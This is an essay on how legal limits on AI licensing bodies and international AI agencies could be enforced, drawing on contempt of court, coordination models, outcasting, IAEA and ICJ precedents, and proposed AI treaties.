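A court can fine an AI developer for breaking an FTC order, and federal marshals can seize the company's property if it refuses to pay. But the marshals work for the government, and no outside force can compel the government to obey in the same way. Madison raised this problem in *Federalist No. 48* in February 1788, before the US Constitution took effect, when he asked whether it was enough to write down the limits of each branch and "trust to these parchment barriers against the encroaching spirit of power".

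Madison thought experience had already shown that written limits were not enough. Pennsylvania had a Council of Censors, which investigated whether each branch of the state government had followed the state constitution. In 1783 and 1784 it found that the legislature had passed many laws without first printing the bills for the public, as the constitution required, and had changed judges' salaries that were supposed to be fixed. The council could censure the legislature and recommend that it repeal a law, but could not annul one. An AI oversight panel that can investigate and publish but cannot block a decision would have much the same weakness.

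### Officials who ignore a court order

Judges have more power than the Council of Censors, but they also depend on other people to enforce their decisions. Alexander Hamilton wrote in *Federalist 78* (1788) that courts have "neither force nor will, but merely judgment", and need the executive's help. In the United States, much of that help comes from the Marshals Service, which is part of the Justice Department. If the director of an AI licensing body ignored a court order to reopen an application, the officers sent to arrest her would ultimately answer to the same president she does.

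A court does not always need this help. Suppose the licensing body unlawfully refuses a licence, the developer releases its model anyway, and the government sues for a penalty. A judge who thinks the refusal was void can dismiss the case without any official having to act. (The developer would be taking a large risk, because the judge might disagree, and some statutes let people challenge an order only before they break it.) Courts are weaker when officials can harm a company without going to a judge, for example by stopping chips at the border or excluding a product from government contracts. The company then needs a court to order the officials to stop, and the order works only if they follow it.

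A judge can hold disobedient officials in contempt of court. Civil contempt pressures them with daily fines or even detention until they obey. Criminal contempt punishes past disobedience, but the president can pardon it, as Trump did in 2017 for Joe Arpaio, an Arizona sheriff. Judges rarely go this far against the federal government. The legal scholar Nicholas Parrillo reviewed decades of cases for a 2018 article and found that higher courts had almost always blocked fines and imprisonment for federal agencies and their officials. Agencies still tried hard to avoid the shame of a contempt finding. *Judges Have One Defense Against Trump They (Mostly) Haven’t Used Yet* (De La Hoz, 2026) reported in February that few judges had used contempt against the current administration, but that this might be about to change.

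In September, according to Raw Story's *Trump's own appointee holds his admin in contempt* (2026), a Trump-appointed judge found the administration in contempt for disobeying three orders by sending a 19-year-old asylum seeker back to El Salvador, where it had already deported him once. Four days later, an appeals court heard arguments about a possible criminal contempt case against officials accused of defying an order by sending more than 100 Venezuelan men to a Salvadoran prison in March 2025. News From The States' *Appeals court poised to allow contempt probe of DHS deportation flights* (2026) reported that most of the judges seemed inclined to let the investigation continue. Eighteen months after the flights, the courts were still deciding whether a judge could investigate them. An AI company that met the same resistance might have replaced the disputed model several times by then.

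These cases concern deportation, one of the administration's highest priorities, so they are weak evidence about how officials treat court orders in general. Federal agencies did comply with the injunction that Anthropic won in March. Disobedience also has consequences that do not depend on marshals. Judges normally presume that officials have acted properly and in good faith, which lawyers call the presumption of regularity. *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation (5th edition)* (Goodman, Watt and Morganstein-Foley, 2026) documents the conduct that has led courts to stop applying this presumption to the administration. Losing it would badly hurt an AI licensing body, because a judge who had caught the agency evading one order would be much less willing to defer to its next scientific prediction.

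### Why governments keep to limits they could break

Officials usually obey courts even without the threat of contempt, which also needs explaining. Goldsmith and Levinson (2009), in *Law for States*, start from the long-standing sceptical objection to international law, that no police force can enforce it against states. They point out that constitutional law has the same weakness, since a supreme court is part of the government it is meant to restrain and controls neither the army nor the budget. Austin had drawn the same comparison to deny that either was strictly law when it applied to a sovereign, whereas Goldsmith and Levinson use it to ask how both work despite this weakness.

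They treat administrative law as an intermediate case. A legislature can clarify the statute that limits an AI agency, which makes the limits less uncertain, but no one above the state can enforce them. In practice an agency is easier to restrain than a whole government, because the president, Congress and the courts can all act against it. When the president takes the agency's side, however, its limits become as hard to enforce as limits on the government itself.

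Some actors obey a rule only because they never wanted to do what it forbids. Most countries that have joined the treaty against genocide had no wish to commit it. Goldsmith and Levinson think that many constitutional rules similarly forbid things that powerful people do not much want to do, and that the Supreme Court has seldom resisted a united national majority for long. An AI agency that is forbidden to refuse licences because of unemployment, and never does, may never have wanted to. But people also obey some rules that disadvantage them. California accepts having only as many senators as Wyoming, and popular presidents leave office after two terms.

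*Parchment and Politics* (Levinson, 2011) brings together several explanations from economics and political science for why legal limits can hold where no court can compel obedience. People often gain more from having a settled rule than they lose by not getting the rule they wanted. After the Supreme Court decided the 2000 presidential election in *Bush v. Gore*, both parties benefited from having one undisputed president. Parties that expect to alternate in office can also agree to restrain themselves in return for the same restraint from their opponents. An administration that refuses a company a licence for supporting the opposition has to expect the next administration to do the same to its own supporters.

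Rules also gain defenders over time, because people invest in them. AI developers would hire staff and design tests around a licensing statute, and companies with licences would want to keep their advantage over those without. Levinson compares this to mortgage tax relief, which created a large group of homeowners determined to keep it. Such defenders make a system durable whether or not it works well. A licensing threshold based on computing power could become a poor guide to danger within a few years and still have powerful companies defending it.

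Levinson's account suggests that the text of a rule has the most influence when little is at stake. Nobody disputes how many senators each state has, but judges and politicians find ways around fairly clear words when the outcome matters enough to them. An AI agency would therefore probably obey a rule about where companies file applications more reliably than a rule about what counts as loss of human control.

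The exchange of restraint also depends on each party expecting to lose power at some point. Republicans after the Civil War and Democrats during the New Deal both attacked the Supreme Court when they had secure majorities. But some progressive Democrats opposed President Roosevelt's 1937 plan to add justices, because they wanted independent courts to protect free speech under later presidents. A government that expected advanced AI to keep it in office permanently would have no such reason to preserve limits on its power.

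Josh Chafetz, a constitutional scholar who replied to Levinson, thought this account neglected political morality. People may accept constitutional limits because they believe they have a duty to follow what the community has decided. A president who steps down on time probably acts from both self-interest and duty, so it is hard to tell the two apart. The difference would matter in a crisis, when officials would gain from breaking the rules and only a sense of duty is left to stop them.

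Hathaway and Shapiro (2011), in *Outcasting*, dispute the premise that nobody can enforce the law against a government. In 1974 the Supreme Court ordered President Nixon to hand over recordings to the Watergate prosecutor, and he did. If he obeyed only because Congress would otherwise have removed him, then the threat of impeachment enforced the order. Nixon might have been able to stay in the White House even if the Senate had convicted him, but he could not have borne the disgrace. Elections, dismissals and budget cuts can also penalize officials who break the law. Hathaway and Shapiro think Goldsmith and Levinson overlook these sanctions because they count only physical force as enforcement.

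A sanction need not be physical, but impeachment and elections still depend on what other people are willing to do. Convicting a president takes two thirds of the Senate, so 34 loyal senators can prevent it however clear the breach. Voters may re-elect an official who ignored a judge, or vote out one who obeyed. When people are free to choose whether to punish a breach, the restraint is mostly a political check, even if a constitution provides the procedure.

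### Two developers and one licensing body

A political check also fails if people who would like to resist are afraid to act alone. Weingast's *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997) models this as a coordination problem. In his account, officials respect citizens' rights when doing so is in their interest, which depends on whether citizens would act together against a violation.

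In a simplified version, two AI developers, A and B, each earn 8 per period. A licensing body can take 3 from one of them, for example by charging a fee that its statute does not allow. No court can stop it, but the developers can challenge it by lobbying Congress and refusing to cooperate with its voluntary programmes. A challenge costs each participating firm 1 and succeeds only if both take part. If the licensing body targets A, the firms earn the following amounts.

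| | B joins the challenge | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| A challenges | A earns 7, B earns 7 | A earns 4, B earns 8 |
| A gives in | A earns 5, B earns 7 | A earns 5, B earns 8 |

If the firms meet this situation only once, B does better by staying out, because it earns 8 that way and 7 if it joins. A can foresee this, and challenging alone would leave it with 4 instead of 5, so A gives in too and the licensing body keeps the money. The firms earn 13 in total, but would have earned 14 if both had resisted.

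The result can change if the firms expect to deal with the licensing body for a long time. Suppose that if B stays out, the body takes 3 from one firm, picked at random, in every later period. B then expects to earn 6.5 in each of those periods, the average of 8 and 5. If both firms join the challenge now, the abuse ends and B earns 8 in every later period. Let δ be B's discount factor, the present value to B of earning 1 in the next period. Since δ + δ² + δ³ and so on adds up to δ/(1 − δ), the two choices are worth:

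- staying out: 8 + 6.5δ/(1 − δ)
- joining: 7 + 8δ/(1 − δ)

Joining is better if 1.5δ/(1 − δ) > 1, which simplifies to δ > 0.4. B therefore joins if it values income in the next period at more than 40 per cent of income today. Most companies value next year's income at much more than that, but a developer might not if it is close to bankruptcy or expects this year's race to decide who dominates the industry.

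B also has to expect A to challenge, because B wastes its money if it joins and A does not. Let *p* be the probability B assigns to A challenging. B joins only if 1.5*p*δ/(1 − δ) is greater than 1. With a discount factor of 0.5, B has to be more than two-thirds sure that A will challenge. If each firm expects the other to do nothing, neither will act, however patient they are.

A written limit can give the firms this confidence. If a statute lists three grounds for refusing a licence and the agency cites a fourth, such as unemployment, both developers can see the breach, and each knows that the other can see it. If the statute allows refusals in "the public interest", B may wonder whether A did something to deserve its treatment. A court can also help, even when it cannot compel anyone, because everyone learns from its ruling at the same time that officials have broken the law. Levinson discusses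 this as the "fire alarm" theory of judicial review.

The range of conduct a law covers may matter as well as its clarity. *Missing Discussions* (Gitmez, Robinson and Shadmehr, 2023) uses a model to explain why the Islamic world did not develop an intellectual tradition of justifying institutional limits on rulers, as the West did. They argue that Islamic law covered so much more than Western law that people could more easily recognise an abuse of power and act together against it. An AI statute that limited refusals but did not mention fees, delays or demands for model weights would leave developers arguing over whether any of these was an abuse.

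The model's least realistic assumption is that the licensing body picks its victims at random. If B's chance of being the victim in any later period is *q*, B joins only if δ is greater than 1/(1 + 3*q*). This threshold is 0.4 when *q* is one half, but about 0.77 when *q* is one in ten. When *q* is zero, B never joins. An agency can therefore weaken the resistance by always targeting the same company, and B may even profit if it takes over A's customers. When the Pentagon excluded Claude, however, a trade association supported Anthropic in court. Its members include Anthropic's competitors, which had reason to fear that they could be next.

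Two developers that can stop an illegal fee by cooperating may also be able to stop a safety test that the statute requires. The people whom a dangerous model might harm have no move in the game. Levinson similarly objects that the fire alarm theory explains why the public might unite against officials, but not why a majority would defend a limit that protects a minority from that majority.

### Enforcement by exclusion

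Refusing to cooperate can be a way to enforce law as well as a form of protest. Hathaway and Shapiro call it "outcasting" when law is enforced by denying lawbreakers the benefits of cooperation and membership. Legal systems often rely on others to carry it out. Medieval Iceland had a legislature and courts for centuries without a police force, and the Catholic Church enforced its law partly through excommunication. Unlike ordinary shunning, outcasting follows rules about who may exclude whom, for what and often for how long.

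International law relies heavily on withholding benefits from countries that break the rules. If the World Trade Organization (WTO) finds that a country has broken its trade rules, the injured country may suspend trade benefits in proportion to the harm. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricts trade in certain chemicals to its members, and a member that breaks the rules can have its trading rights suspended. This is a clever design because damage to the ozone layer harms everyone, so other countries can hardly retaliate in kind, but they can withhold trade that the offender values.

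Exclusion works badly against a country that others depend on. Antigua won a WTO case against the United States over restrictions on internet gambling, and an arbitrator let it suspend American intellectual property rights worth up to $21 million a year. Antigua, which bought more than half its imports from the United States and depended on it for security, had not done so by 2011, when Hathaway and Shapiro were writing. A commenter on Opinio Juris' *Outcasting* (2011), a summary of their argument, asked whether such exclusion was reserved for countries like Kenya. The WTO has since weakened because the United States has blocked appointments to its appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. A country that loses a case can now often avoid retaliation by filing an appeal, because no one can hear it.

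Members of an AI treaty could threaten to withhold advanced chips, cloud computing or access to markets from a country that violates it. Withholding chips would be especially effective because few companies can make the best ones. The threat would work against most countries, but much less well against the United States, since American companies design many of the chips that other members would have to withhold.

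AI companies could try to exclude each other too. For example, cloud providers might agree to refuse computing power to any developer that breaks a shared safety rule. In the United States, they would first need to consider antitrust law. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs, and set up their own tribunals to hear disputes. The Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal even if the copying was itself wrongful. The cloud providers would be safer if Congress authorised their agreement.

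### How an international AI body could enforce its rules

Suppose a treaty creates an international AI agency without a court of its own. Its charter lets it inspect data centres, and lets it order a pause in training only to prevent the three risks in the earlier licensing example. A member might break the treaty by hiding a training run, and the agency would need a way to enforce the rules. The agency might also exceed its charter by ordering a pause to protect jobs, and members would need a way to enforce the charter against it. Existing international bodies provide much more for enforcing rules against members than for enforcing a charter against the body itself.

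The usual model for the first is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Under its statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the director general, who passes the report to a board of 35 member countries. The board calls on the country to remedy the non-compliance and informs all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the country does not comply within a reasonable time, the board can cut off the agency's assistance and ask for the return of materials. The agency can also suspend the country's membership rights. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member.

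Enforcement through the IAEA and the UN Security Council can take years. The IAEA reported undeclared nuclear work in Iran in 2003, but its board did not formally find non-compliance until September 2005. The board reported the case to the Security Council in February 2006, and the Council imposed its first sanctions on Iran that December. North Korea's case reached the Council in 1993. The country left the IAEA the following year, withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

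An AI agency would have less time, because a developer could finish a secret training run in months. If it copied the IAEA, it would also rely on the Security Council for sanctions, which the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto. The agency could expect the Council to act against a small country that hid a data centre, but not against the United States or China, the leading AI powers and the countries most likely to build the most dangerous models.

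### How members could enforce the body's charter

A member that thinks the agency has exceeded its charter could not sue it at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, because only states can be parties to cases there. The member could sue another state only if that state had consented to the court's jurisdiction for the particular dispute, in a treaty or by a general declaration. More than 70 states have made such declarations, but Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council among them. The United States withdrew its declaration in the 1980s, after the court agreed to hear Nicaragua's complaint about American support for rebels. It lost the case in 1986 and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

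The AI treaty could give the International Court of Justice jurisdiction in advance. The 1944 convention on civil aviation lets the council of the UN's aviation agency decide certain disputes between member states, and the losing state can appeal to the court. Four Arab states did so in a dispute with Qatar over closed airspace, but the court rejected their appeals in 2020. Under a similar clause, a country that ignored an improper pause and lost its access to chips could bring a case against the countries that cut it off. The court might then have to decide whether the pause was valid.

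The ICJ can also give advisory opinions to the General Assembly, the Security Council and other UN bodies authorized to request them. These opinions are not normally binding. A single member cannot request one, so a country that loses a vote in the agency would have to persuade the majority to request an opinion on its own decision.

The court's most important opinion on acts beyond an organisation's powers is *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962). France and the Soviet Union had refused to pay for peacekeeping forces in the Congo, and the Soviet Union had also refused to pay for an earlier force in the Middle East. The Soviet Union argued that the General Assembly had taken over the Security Council's role. By nine votes to five, the court held that the costs were expenses of the UN. It noted that the UN Charter has no procedure for testing whether the acts of UN organs are valid,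 so each organ must at first judge its own powers. The court presumes that the UN has the power to take any action appropriate for fulfilling one of its stated purposes.

This presumption would make a broadly written AI charter hard to enforce. If the agency's stated purpose were "to ensure that AI benefits humanity", it could connect almost any pause to that purpose. A member would have a much better argument if the charter listed the three grounds and barred the agency from ordering a pause for any other reason.

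The two countries still did not pay. A UN member that falls two years behind on its contributions is supposed to lose its vote in the General Assembly, and the United States wanted to apply this rule to the Soviet Union. The Assembly avoided formal votes for most of its 1964 session so that the question would not arise, and the United States gave up in 1965. Even with the court's support, the UN had failed to enforce its rules against a powerful member. Members can also refuse to fund an AI agency, and they can do so as easily when it has stayed within its powers as when it has exceeded them.

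The ICJ had more success with a narrower question about a UN shipping agency. The agency's founding treaty reserved at least eight seats on its safety committee for "the largest ship-owning nations". In 1959 the members did not elect Liberia or Panama to the committee, though both had some of the largest registered fleets, because foreigners owned most of their ships. The court advised in 1960 that this breached the treaty, and the agency replaced the committee. The rule was definite, and the other members lost little by obeying it. This fits Levinson's view of where written text has most influence.

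Companies and individuals would have to sue in a national court, where international organisations usually have immunity. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), Indian farmers and fishermen sued the part of the World Bank that lends to private businesses, over pollution from a coal power station it had helped finance. A 1945 American statute gives international organisations the "same immunity" as foreign governments, which was almost complete at the time. The Supreme Court held that international organisations now have only the immunity foreign governments have today, which does not cover certain commercial activities. The plaintiffs still lost, because lower courts found that their claim was based mainly on conduct in India.

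If an international AI agency ordered a developer to stop training, *Jam* would offer the developer little help, because inspecting data centres and ordering pauses are not commercial activities. The Supreme Court also noted that an organisation's founding treaty can give it more immunity than the statute does. An AI treaty could instead waive immunity for certain claims, such as compensation when inspectors leak a company's model weights.

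A developer might do better to sue its own government. The agency would have no police, so a national authority would have to carry out the pause, and a national court might be able to review that authority's actions. Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, used this approach after the Security Council listed him as a supporter of terrorism and the EU froze his assets. The EU's Court of Justice could not annul the UN listing, but in 2008 it annulled the EU regulation as it applied to him, because he had not had a fair chance to answer the accusations. The next year, the Security Council created an ombudsperson to review requests for removal from one of its lists.

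An organisation can also accept a tribunal's jurisdiction over a limited class of disputes, and many do so for disputes with their staff. In 2002 the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons dismissed its director-general, José Bustani, at the urging of the United States. An international labour tribunal whose jurisdiction the organisation had accepted ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him damages, but he did not return to the job. An AI agency could use a similar tribunal to protect its chief inspector from political dismissal, though the prospect of damages might not deter a large member from seeking the inspector's removal.

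### What proposals for AI agreements provide

The international AI bodies that governments have created so far have little power to abuse. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue between governments, neither of which can order a country or company to do anything. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, imposes legal duties on the countries that join. They have to report to a conference of members, and they settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. The convention creates no court or inspectorate, and countries need not apply it to activities that protect national security.

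In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a stronger body, an international organisation that would certify countries whose AI regulation met agreed standards. Members would refuse to import AI-dependent goods from uncertified countries or to export specialised chips to them. This is outcasting in Hathaway and Shapiro's sense. It would give companies in excluded countries a reason to demand better regulation at home. But unfairly denying a country a certificate could damage its whole technology industry, so countries would need a way to appeal.

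The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty in 2025 that would ban training runs using more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. If a country tried to build superintelligence, members could start with trade restrictions and sanctions, and use sabotage or military force as a last resort. The draft would allow these measures against countries that had never joined.

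A country that had not joined the draft treaty could object that treaties bind only the states that agree to them. The UN Charter, which prevails over other treaties, also forbids the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. The draft's supporters would answer that building superintelligence threatens every country's survival, so stopping it is self-defence. Whether that argument holds depends on how imminent the danger is, and a court might not rule on that before an attack. In practice, the countries with the strongest armed forces would decide for themselves when the treaty permitted an attack.

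Both proposals give more attention to countries that defy the agreement than to an agency that misuses it. Drafters could borrow a remedy from the 1946 convention on the UN's privileges and immunities. When the UN and a member disagree about that convention, the UN must ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion, which both sides have agreed in advance to treat as decisive. An AI treaty could require the agency to request an opinion whenever a member formally disputed a pause, and could make the pause expire after 90 days unless the agency's board renewed it. The time limit would matter because the court often takes a year or more to give an opinion. The United States or China could still ignore both the court and the agency. The procedure would be most useful to smaller members, which could not ignore either one without risking their supply of chips.
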